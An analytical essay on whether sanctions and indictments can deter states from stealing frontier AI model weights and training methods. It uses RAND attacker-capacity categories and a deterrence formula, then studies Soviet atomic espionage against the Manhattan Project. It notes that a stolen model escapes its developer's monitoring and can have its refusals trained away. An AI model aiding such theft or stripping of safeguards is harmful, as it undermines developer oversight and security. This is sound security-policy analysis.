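# Whether penalties can still deter the theft of AI models when the stakes are decisive

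## How penalties are meant to deter theft, and why high stakes might defeat them

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by making them expect to lose more than they gain from it. Governments use it against burglars, tax evaders and hostile armies, and they now try to use it against foreign states that steal artificial intelligence (AI) technology. They rely mostly on indictments, sanctions and agreed norms about what states may spy for. These measures impose limited losses, some time after the theft. That may be enough to protect the design of a turbine. Some people argue that it cannot protect an AI model that would give its holder a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals, because no sanction compares with that advantage. They usually cite the Soviet theft of American atomic bomb secrets in the 1940s.

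Theorists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed or of little use if it does. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, explains denial with the example of a parked car. An alarm makes theft harder, and leaving nothing valuable inside makes it pointless. Similarly, a developer can make an AI model harder to steal by locking down its data centres, and a government can make a stolen model harder to use by restricting chip exports.

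The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, adds two further means of deterrence, norms and entanglement. Norms deter because breaking them damages the offender's reputation, and entanglement deters because an attacker that depends on its victim also suffers from the harm it does. Nye also warns against thinking about hacking as if it were nuclear war. The United States has aimed to prevent every nuclear attack, but it treats most hacking like crime, which it tries to keep at a low level. Keeping thefts rare may not be enough when a model is decisive, because a thief needs to copy the file only once.

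### What a state can take from an AI developer

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them costs far more than running the model. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). Sella Nevo, who led that work, made the same comparison in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A thief avoids hundreds of millions of dollars in costs and might get years ahead of where it would otherwise be. It also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away any refusals the developer built in.

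Whoever copies the weights still needs chips to run them on. At RAND's ceiling price of half a cent per thousand tokens, the cost is trivial for a single user, but a state seeking strategic advantage would want a great many copies working day and night. A hypothetical workload of 100,000 copies, each producing a million tokens an hour, would cost about $4.4 billion a year at that price, assuming the state could get the chips. Without them, it could use only a small fraction of the stolen model's capability.

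A stolen model may also be worth less for other reasons. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the hardware and scale to match the original developer's prices. He expects the weights to reveal the model's architecture but little else about how to build the next one. And if freely downloadable models trail the best ones by a couple of months, stealing a released model gives the thief only a couple of months' advantage over waiting for a free equivalent.

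His exception is a model that the developer uses internally and has not released. If such a model made AI research five times faster, a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much and perhaps overtake the leader. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published before the White House issued its AI Action Plan, also ranks internal models as the most valuable target and lists military and cyber uses for them. It suggests that a thief short of chips could use the stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones and run those instead. That is plausible, but the piece is an appeal for government help and does not estimate how much capability would survive the transfer.

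Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building and training models, have a different kind of value from weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that weights confer a capability that is ready to use, while a new training method can improve every model its holder builds from then on. It cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A state that had stolen this technique before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made each of its own models far more usable. Here too, the thief needs chips, along with data and engineers, because a method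 is worth little without them. Secrets are also easier to steal than weights, since some can be passed on in conversation.

A rival can also train its own model on another model's outputs, which requires no break-in. This is called distillation, and several companies have complained about it.

The theft of AI methods and models is strategically important partly because the field advances so quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that methods have improved about threefold a year while the computing power behind the leading models has grown about fivefold, for a combined gain of more than tenfold a year. At that rate, a stolen lead of a year or two is large, and they describe access to the best methods as a lever in the competition between great powers. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND researchers have even designed purpose-built facilities meant to prevent the most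 advanced states from stealing trained models.

### The attackers RAND had in mind

The terms used for this threat come from the 2024 RAND study, whose team interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 covers criminal syndicates of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and also insiders, who have less money but already have access to the building. OC4 covers the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services, with around 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million. RAND judged that the top cyber powers could each run more than 100 such operations a year.

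OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND described such an operation as 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that their service had built up over decades. RAND acknowledged that states rarely mount such operations, but many of the national security experts it interviewed knew of attacks at this level, the vast majority of which had never become public. A count of known cases would therefore understate the danger. RAND matched the highest of its five security levels to OC5, and even there it said only that the defences could "plausibly" stop most of these operations. Denial is therefore far from assured against the most capable states, so deterring them depends heavily on the threat of punishment.

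### The basic model

The usual way to reason about such threats is an inequality. In the version that Wikipedia gives under *Deterrence theory*, a threat works when the cost it carries, times the chance that the deterrer carries it out, exceeds the benefit of the act times the chance that the act succeeds. For theft by a state it helps to split the deterrer's chance in two, because the victim may fail to find the culprit or may find it and then do nothing. The threat deters a state when

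q × t × S > p × B

Here p is the chance that the theft succeeds, and B is what the state would gain from it beyond what it would achieve unaided. The chance of attribution, q, is the chance that the victim establishes who did it well enough to act. t is the chance that the victim then carries out its threat, and S is the size of the penalty. Deterrence depends on the would-be thief's own estimate of each. Strategists call its estimate of t credibility.

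Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft has an even chance of success (p = 0.5), the victim has a one-in-five chance of identifying the thief (q = 0.2), and punishment is then certain (t = 1). A theft worth $1 billion has an expected gain of $500 million. Because the thief has only a one-in-five chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion to outweigh that gain. If the prize is worth $100 billion, the penalty must exceed $250 billion.

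| Invented case | Penalty needed if the gain is $1 billion | Penalty needed if the gain is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, q = 0.2, t = 1 | $2.5 billion | $250 billion |
| Threat carried out only half the time (t = 0.5) | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Much better attribution (q = 0.8) | $0.625 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Much better security (p = 0.1) | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |

Denial mainly affects p, and punishment mainly affects S. Nakao (2019) draws a similar distinction for war in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, where spending on denial raises the chance of defeating an attack and spending on punishment raises the aggressor's losses from attacking. Denial can also lower B, as chip controls do when they leave a thief with a model it can barely run.

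The inequality omits the cost of the operation itself. A state that expects to gain $500 million from a theft will not spend $1 billion on an OC5 campaign, whatever penalty the victim threatens. Good security can therefore deter even the best attackers from ordinary thefts by making the operation cost more than the theft is worth. When $100 billion is at stake, a $1 billion campaign costs too little by comparison to deter them.

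Attribution matters because q is often the smallest number in the calculation. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) formally models one defender facing several possible attackers. The defender can miss an attack, detect one that never happened or blame the wrong party. Missed attacks are a particular danger when files are copied, because the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. A state that steals more becomes the natural suspect, which reduces suspicion of the others. The paper cites the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which American authorities say Russian military hackers routed through North Korean addresses.

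Nye is less pessimistic about attribution, which he treats as a matter of degree. A government can draw on spies and intercepted communications as well as computer forensics, and the attacker never knows how much it has seen. That uncertainty itself has some deterrent effect. But he grants that it is hard to quickly get proof good enough for a court.

### Two opposed predictions

Suppose first that the stakes rise but penalties stay where they are, because there is only so much trade to cut off and only so many officials to indict. With the same invented chances, a fixed penalty of $10 billion deters thefts worth up to $4 billion. Perfect attribution would raise that limit to $20 billion. A prize of $100 billion would still be worth trying to steal even if the thief were certain to be caught and punished. On this view, deterrence fails for any given state once the prize passes a certain value,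 rather than eroding gradually as AI improves.

The problem could be worse than that, because punishment comes after the theft. A state that has gained a decisive advantage by then may be able to refuse the punishment or retaliate. The victim would know this and might decide not to punish it, in which case t falls as B rises.

The contrary prediction starts from the owner's loss. When someone copies a model, the owner still has it but is no longer the only one who does. With an ordinary trade secret that may mean some lost sales, but being the only holder is nearly the whole value of a model that could settle who holds power, so the owner loses about as much as the thief gains. An owner facing such a loss has reason to threaten far more than sanctions, and to mean it, so both S and t rise. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), builds on this reasoning and would have rivals deter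 bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

If the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, the size of the gain doesn't affect whether the penalty deters theft. With the invented chances above, any penalty of more than two and a half times the gain is enough, so a threat of three times the gain deters a $100 billion theft as well as a $1 billion one. The disagreement is therefore about whether t × S grows as fast as B, which can't be settled from the formula.

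In a model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender always benefits from acquiring a means of retaliation more destructive than any it had before. This favours the view that escalation (a move to a more severe level of conflict, up to military force) could restore deterrence. But acquiring a milder means can sometimes weaken deterrence, presumably because the defender is then tempted to use it when only the harsher response would have deterred the attacker. This second result is a concern for governments that usually respond to theft with an indictment, which is a mild form of retaliation.

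Yet the harsher the penalty, the worse it is to inflict it on the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A government can threaten sanctions and act on a strong suspicion, but if it threatens force it will want to be nearly sure. Nye notes that governments seek high assurance precisely to avoid escalating against the wrong state. Raising S may thus lower q, the chance of an attribution good enough to act on. Retaliation also cannot bring back a stolen model, so the victim has less reason to carry out a dangerous threat once the theft has happened. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can bind itself in advance, but that its best policy may be to retaliate less where the evidence is especially ambiguous.

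### Fear of falling behind

So far, B has been a gain for a thief who is comfortable and wants more. But a state considering stealing a decisive model may believe it is about to lose its standing or security to whoever already has the model. People seem to treat choices about avoiding a loss differently from choices about making a gain.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), asked people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Four in five took the sure money. When the same amounts were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, although it would cost them more on average. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and each further loss hurts less than the one before.

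Political scientists began applying research on loss aversion to international politics in the early 1990s. Robert Jervis, in *Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992), argued that states run very high risks mostly when they believe that doing nothing would bring a certain loss. Jack Levy, who reviewed the field in the same decade, concluded that leaders risk more to keep a position than to improve one. He also cautioned that the experiments use known odds and modest sums, that leaders often decide in groups, and that outsiders have difficulty establishing what a leader regards as the status quo.

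Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a loss weighs twice as much in the inequality as an equal gain. A state tempted by a gain of $1 billion counts only the penalty double, so a penalty above $1.25 billion deters it. If the same state steals to avoid losing $1 billion, it counts both sides double, and the threshold returns to $2.5 billion. Fear of falling behind therefore doubles the penalty needed to deter theft. A state that already expects a national defeat will hardly feel the added loss from sanctions.

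The model's owner also fears losing its lead, so loss aversion should make it accept more risk to protect that lead. This makes the owner's threat to punish theft more believable, even though loss aversion also makes the thief harder to deter. With both sides willing to take more risk, conflict between them becomes more likely.

### Who pays

The inequality treats the thief as a single actor with one set of gains and losses. In practice a state acts through people, and they face different penalties from the state itself. An engineer who copies files for a foreign government risks prison. The government that asked for them risks sanctions, expulsions or embarrassment, and often only if someone can show that it made the request. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* treats naming the party ultimately responsible as a distinct kind of attribution, which involves much more legal and political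 judgement than other kinds. A prosecutor can therefore convict the engineer without the government facing any penalty.

Punishing agents can still affect the state. If the threat of prison scares off recruits, the state finds it harder to place or buy an insider, and its chance of success falls. In the model, a penalty on the agent therefore acts on the state as denial, because it lowers p without changing the state's own S. This matters because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence (spying through people, including staff who let things slip) as the most serious threat to algorithmic secrets. But the state can compensate by paying more, appealing to recruits' beliefs, or using hackers who stay at home, beyond the reach of foreign courts. A long sentence for an agent is therefore weak evidence that the state behind him was deterred.

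No government publishes its estimates of p, q or B, and nobody has yet shown how states behave when they could steal a decisive AI model. The historical evidence comes from cases in which states took or sought strategic technology under some threat of penalty. A list of only known thefts would be misleading, because deterrence failed in every one, so the list also has to include states that wanted a technology and gave it up. We can compare these cases by asking the same four questions about each.

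1. What did the state stand to gain, over what it could have achieved unaided?
2. What was it threatened with beforehand? A penalty that nobody announced or expected cannot have deterred anyone, however heavy it turned out to be.
3. What did the state itself pay, as distinct from its agents?
4. Did its conduct change, and if it did, was the threat the reason?

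## Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, led by the United States with Britain and Canada as partners, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Soviet Union was allied with all three countries against Germany but had no part in the project. It spied on the project, and on 29 August 1949 it tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

### From a British report to a Soviet project

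In July 1941 the MAUD committee of British physicists concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a Soviet agent got the committee's report to Moscow by October. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995), a US Department of Energy history, says the first news probably came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who saw papers on the subject. Moscow did nothing with the report. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and the secret police, suspected a trap because the material was so good.

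Interest revived in 1942. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin in April. In September Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible, and Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of the work. Kurchatov read the stolen MAUD report and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had believed. But the project stayed small. As late as May 1945, he and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for his laboratory.

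Soviet intelligence officers pursued atomic research harder than Stalin did. They code-named it ENORMOZ and pressed their stations in the United States to find sources, but the KGB (the state security service, then under other names) had little success there until 1944. The historian John Earl Haynes, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), partly blames Stalin, whose purges had left the American station with one experienced officer by early 1941. American counterintelligence also stopped several attempts. When the FBI saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meet an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, the US Army activated his reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, lost his place in the project after he offered his help to a local communist organiser whose house the FBI had bugged.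 The authorities removed suspects rather than waiting for enough evidence to prosecute them, because they wanted to stop leaks quickly.

### Four sources at Los Alamos

The most valuable agent was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. The British sent him to New York and then to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. The KGB lost contact with him when he moved to Los Alamos, and found him again months later when he visited his sister.

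Fuchs told Kurchatov's team about a problem they could not have discovered themselves, because they had no plutonium to test. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can set off the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. Holloway says this information was completely new to the team. Firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, is too slow to avoid the problem, so Los Alamos used implosion, in which shaped explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides at once. Fuchs also gave the Soviet scientists a detailed description of the bomb.

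Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, sought out Soviet intelligence while on leave in the autumn of 1944. He passed on less than Fuchs did, but his data on implosion helped confirm what Fuchs had said. David Greenglass, an army machinist, worked on models of the explosive assembly. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of engineers spying for Moscow, recruited him through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos, but none of them knew about the others. Haynes points out that this was close to ideal for the KGB, because it could check a senior scientist's reports against those of a junior scientist and a machinist.

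The fourth spy stayed hidden for decades. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) used FBI files to identify him as Oscar Seborer, an army technician with training in electrical engineering. The evidence for what he gave away is second-hand. In 1955, a lawyer who had acted as a go-between told an FBI informant, in a note he then burned, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar Seborer* disputes a newspaper's claim that he probably knew more than the other three spies. The laboratory's records suggest that he knew a good deal about the circuits that fired the explosives but had limited knowledge of the rest, whereas Fuchs knew as much about the implosion bomb as anyone.

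Soviet intelligence closely predicted the first American nuclear test. According to *Rare Photos of the Soviet Bomb Project* (Wellerstein, 2012), a report prepared for Beria on 28 February 1945 forecast an explosion on about 10 July, from a device containing 5 kilograms of plutonium. The test took place on 16 July and used about 6 kilograms.

### Building the copy

The American bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 turned the Soviet bomb project from laboratory research into a national emergency. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree setting up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, even though the country had just lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

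Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They could not tell most of their colleagues where the information came from. Many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for extraordinary intuition.

Even with the drawings, the Soviets had to make their own plutonium. The team started an experimental reactor in December 1946 and had a production reactor running by June 1948, though technical faults later forced them to shut it down for a time. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, so the test in August 1949 was about two years behind the Soviet schedule, although the Americans were shocked that it came so early.

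### How much time the theft saved

Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme cluster around one to two years. OSTI gives at least 12 to 18 months, while the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives only "months or even years".

The argument that espionage saved the Soviets a great deal of work and money rests mostly on the mistakes it helped them avoid. The Americans had tried several ways of separating uranium and producing plutonium, some of which failed or cost far too much. Haynes argues that the spies told Moscow which ones worked, so the Soviets needed only a fraction of the time, money and labour. He grants that Soviet scientists already understood the theory. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a RAND team that read Soviet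 papers from 1939 and 1940 found Soviet nuclear physics as advanced as any other country's.

Soviet scientists resented the claim that spies, rather than physicists, were responsible for their bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov reject it in *The Khariton version*. Both they and the intelligence veterans they were answering had an interest in claiming credit for their own profession. Mark Kramer, a Cold War specialist at Harvard quoted in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, thinks espionage helped the scientists much more than they admitted.

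Another objection is that a lack of resources, rather than bomb design, held the programme up. Wellerstein calls the supply of raw uranium the key to its timetable, and Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says that the uranium shortage, ruined heavy industry and competing civilian needs slowed the Soviets most. In August 1945 they did not know where most of their ore would come from. Central Asia had some deposits, and Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, begins the history of the Soviet bomb with a radium mine there rather than with the spies. The large finds came in 1946, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Before that, Khariton had located 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this cache saved a year on the first experimental reactor, about as much as the lower estimates credit to all the spying.

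The two views are easier to reconcile given that a bomb needs both material and a design, and whichever comes later sets the date. The Soviets had enough plutonium in mid-1949. The stolen drawings saved no time if Soviet designers working alone would have been ready by then, and two years if they would have needed until 1951. The second Soviet test, in September 1951, used the designers' own bomb, but this is only weak evidence for the longer estimate. By then they had learned from copying the American bomb, and had also spent years on the copy that they could have given to their own design. Espionage also helped the Soviets produce material, by pointing Kurchatov to reactors and processes that worked. A saving of one to two years therefore seems reasonable even if uranium set the pace, but nobody can establish the figure precisely.

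### What Moscow stood to gain

The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over 49 months from the first test in July 1945. If espionage saved the Soviets 12 to 18 months, the monopoly would have lasted between a quarter and just over a third longer without it.

A delay of even a year in the Soviet bomb could have mattered a great deal, because the first test would then have come in August 1950, two months after North Korea invaded the South. Haynes notes that when Stalin allowed the invasion, he gave the bomb as one of three reasons, along with the communist victory in China and an American speech that left South Korea outside the area the United States promised to defend. Stalin might still have gone ahead for the other two reasons.

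The atomic bomb may not have been a decisive prize. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that the balance of power had been destroyed, which sounds like a leader trying to recover from a loss. But most of the theft from Los Alamos happened earlier, while he was still giving the bomb project modest resources. Even after Hiroshima, according to Holloway, Soviet military planners under Stalin did not treat fission bombs as decisive weapons. The bomb did not prove decisive for the Americans either. They were the only nuclear power when the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but they could not simply order the Soviets to stop.

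The Soviet Union stole very valuable information without knowing, at first, how valuable it was. The spying was cheap, since several of the best sources volunteered and Fuchs turned down $1,500 from his courier. A state can be willing to steal when spying is this cheap, even if it does not believe that its future depends on the result.

### What Moscow had to fear

During the theft, nobody had threatened the Soviet state with a specific penalty for it. Manhattan Project officials wanted to keep the bomb secret from Moscow, but the United States needed the Soviet army to defeat Germany and later wanted its help against Japan. According to Haynes, American counterintelligence ranked the Soviets fourth among its targets, after the Germans, Japanese and Italians.

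Moscow also had recent experience of American leniency. In 1941 the FBI arrested the head of the KGB's New York station, who lacked diplomatic immunity. The United States released him in exchange for some Americans' Russian wives, who had been refused permission to leave the Soviet Union, and he went on to a successful career. The quiet removal of suspects from the bomb project also imposed no penalty on the Soviet government.

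President Truman could have warned Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. A committee of his advisers had recommended telling Stalin that the United States was building the bomb and knew that the Soviets were working on one too, but Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway judges that Stalin would still have wanted a bomb if Truman had said more, and might have taken even a friendly disclosure as a threat.

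The US Espionage Act of 1917 allowed death or up to 30 years in prison for passing defence secrets to a foreign government in wartime, and British law allowed up to 14 years. These penalties did not stop Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall or David Greenglass from spying for the Soviet Union. Greenglass later testified that he expected two great powers with the bomb to offset each other, and that this might be the best road to peace. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who passed on information from the project in Canada, said that he had acted for the safety of mankind and found the whole affair painful. The threat of prison is a weak deterrent to people who think they are preventing a war. But the penalties may have deterred other people, who would not appear in espionage files.

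Congress increased the penalties for atomic espionage after Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had already passed on the main facts about the plutonium bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for passing on restricted atomic data with intent to harm the United States or help another country. It also allowed life imprisonment or death, even in peacetime, if the spy meant to harm the United States and the jury recommended that sentence. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an article published by the CIA, notes that the Act also restricted much atomic data to Americans with a security clearance. This hurt Britain more than any other ally, because it lost access to a programme it had helped to build.

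### What the state paid and what its agents paid

British and American authorities identified the main spies years after the theft. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed Nunn May. US Army codebreakers were working on Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s, in a project known as Venona. The decoded messages led to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His information led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg. The KGB had sent one courier to both Fuchs and Greenglass, which Haynes considers a serious mistake. Without it, there would have been no Rosenberg case.

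| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist at Los Alamos | 14-year sentence in Britain; served nine |
| Alan Nunn May | Physicist in Canada | Ten-year sentence |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | 15-year sentence after cooperating |
| Ruth Greenglass | Courier and recruiter | No charge |
| Julius and Ethel Rosenberg | He ran a spy network; she at times assisted | Executed on 19 June 1953 |
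| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | No charge |
| Oscar Seborer | Technician at Los Alamos | Left the United States in 1951; died in Moscow in 2015 |
| Bruno Pontecorvo | Physicist in Canada | Fled to the Soviet Union in 1950; received two Orders of Lenin |

These punishments bore little relation to the damage each person did. Fuchs did by far the most damage and served nine years, while the Rosenbergs, who had never worked on the project, were executed. The US government apparently hoped that the death sentences would make them name other agents, but they refused. In a last appeal, lawyers argued that the 1946 Act should have applied to the Rosenbergs, which would have required a jury to recommend the death penalty. The Supreme Court rejected that argument on the day of the execution.

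Hall escaped prosecution because he admitted nothing under questioning and the evidence against him lay in the Venona cables, which the government was unwilling to expose in open court. Since his spying seemed to have ended, the government dropped the matter. The public learned of his role only when the cables were released in the mid-1990s. The FBI had identified Hall with evidence good enough for an intelligence agency, but prosecutors could not use it. A private warning or a sanction against Moscow would not have required a trial, but it too might have led the Soviets to ask how the Americans knew.

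The Soviet Union faced few penalties. After the Gouzenko affair became public in 1946, Moscow admitted that embassy staff had received secret information from Canadians, dismissed the information as unimportant and withdrew its military attaché. In 1950 it denied any connection with Fuchs. American prosecutors indicted the Soviet consular official Anatoli Yakovlev with the Rosenbergs, but he had left the United States in 1946. Neither the United States nor Britain publicly cited the theft as a reason for trade sanctions or a break in relations. Both restricted exports to the Soviet Union from the late 1940s, but as part of a much wider conflict over Europe.

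The Soviets did face a serious response to the bomb itself. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Within weeks Stalin ordered one too, after Beria advised him that it would be very difficult and expensive but that the enemy would have one. Moscow would probably have faced much the same response if Soviet scientists had designed their first bomb without help. A response to having the weapon, however it was obtained, deters theft only if it makes the weapon not worth having.

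### Soviet caution after Gouzenko

The KGB and GRU took the risk of exposure seriously. After Gouzenko defected, followed a few weeks later by the American courier Elizabeth Bentley, they suspended contact with many agents in North America and withdrew officers whose names the defectors knew. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and had no regular Soviet contact until 1947.

Then the spying resumed. In 1948 Fuchs handed over material from a conference at Los Alamos on how a hydrogen bomb might work. The KGB had also offered to pay Greenglass's tuition if he would study at the University of Chicago and return to atomic research, but the university rejected him. Moscow seems to have paused to protect its sources rather than because it feared reprisals. In the deterrence inequality, the defections had raised the chance of being caught, and Moscow changed its methods but still considered the secrets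 worth stealing.

Soviet leaders were also careful about the bomb. In 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that the atomic secret was no longer secret. Gordin argues that such claims helped deter an American attack before the Soviets had a weapon, and that the Soviets kept quiet after their 1949 test for fear of provoking an attack before they had a stockpile. Stalin seems to have been less worried about an immediate war. Holloway finds that he expected the next big war in 20 or 30 years, and thought giving way to American pressure would only invite more of it. He wanted to avoid war but was determined not to look intimidated. A threat of force might have made him more cautious, but it might equally have made him hurry.

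### The threat that Washington did not make

Some Americans wanted to use force to preserve the American atomic monopoly. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unreliable country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could become dangerous. Some air force officers were sympathetic to preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it grows stronger. In Britain the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

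The US government never adopted the idea of preventive war. It had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947, and it had sent most of its wartime army home while large Soviet forces remained in central Europe. NSC 68, a policy paper written in 1950 after the first Soviet atomic test, concluded that an atomic attack alone would probably not force a surrender or prevent the Soviets from overrunning most of Europe and Asia. It added that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack morally repugnant. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950.

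A threat would also have required some knowledge of how close the Soviets were to a bomb, and the Americans had very little. *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb*, a CIA history, reports that the first American intelligence estimate, in October 1946, gave the question one paragraph and that the analysts had hardly any evidence. Groves had told Congress in 1945 that the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, nearly four years after it actually took place. Officials had little reason to risk a war over a danger they believed to be years away.

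Groves's confidence came partly from his efforts to deny the Soviets uranium, which were much more vigorous than any policy of punishment. According to Gordin, he had bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium through a secret trust. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany that was due to pass to the Soviets, and Allied aircraft bombed a German uranium plant on Groves's orders. Soviet intelligence knew about both operations. The operations hampered the Soviet programme, but Groves had overestimated how rare uranium was. He also hadn't expected the Soviet government to use prisoners to dig ore that was too poor to be worth mining in America.

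### What the precedent can prove about AI

This history is good evidence that a capable intelligence service will make a great effort to steal a strategic technology, even from an ally, and that heavy sentences for agents may not stop it. It also shows that a state can commit a very damaging theft and face almost no penalty. Anyone who thinks indictments alone would protect a decisive AI model has to explain why this case would not be repeated.

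The Soviet case is much weaker evidence that a state would ignore a serious threat, because the United States didn't make one. Moscow had reason to expect that, if discovered, it would lose some agents and face some embarrassing press coverage, and it was right. But the United States would not threaten war even to keep its nuclear monopoly, because such a threat was dangerous and hard to believe. The owner of a decisive AI model could face the same difficulty.

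Writers on AI have used the atomic precedent for several purposes. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI companies' secrets with nuclear ones to argue for far tighter security. In one of his main examples, American physicists kept their measurements of graphite secret, and German physicists, who had wrongly ruled graphite out for reactors, relied on scarce heavy water instead. The example supports denying rivals access to secrets, but it has no bearing on whether punishment works. Gordin argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) should be harder to predict than the Soviet bomb. The Americans were watching one rival attempt something they had already done, and most of them still got the date wrong. He does not discuss theft, but his point also bears on any plan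 to threaten a rival that gets too close to a decisive model, since the threat depends on someone noticing in time.

The comparison fits some kinds of AI theft better than others. Fuchs gave away knowledge, which most resembles algorithmic secrets. The Soviets needed four more years, a new industry and hundreds of thousands of workers to turn it into a bomb. A state that stole model weights and already had the chips to run them might benefit within days, leaving the owner almost no time to discover the theft and respond. A state without the chips would be in roughly Kurchatov's position in 1945, when he had plans for a bomb but was desperately short of uranium. The Soviets made up their shortage by mining poorer ore, but a state short of chips would have no similar option, because advanced chips come from a few extremely complex factories. Cutting off the material, as Groves tried to do with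 uranium, might therefore work better for AI than it did for the bomb, at least until the rival learned to make the chips itself.

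## Nuclear sanctions that failed in Pakistan and threats that worked in South Korea and Taiwan

The Soviet Union stole the atomic bomb without facing an announced penalty. After India's nuclear test in May 1974, Congress wrote sanctions into law, so by the late 1970s a government that wanted a bomb could find out in advance how the United States would punish it. Pakistan went ahead anyway, using designs that one of its citizens had stolen in the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan also had secret bomb programmes in the 1970s, and both gave them up under American pressure.

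A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Pakistan enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. South Korea and Taiwan mostly pursued plutonium, which a reprocessing plant extracts from used reactor fuel. Both technologies also serve civilian nuclear power, so all three governments could claim their interest was peaceful.

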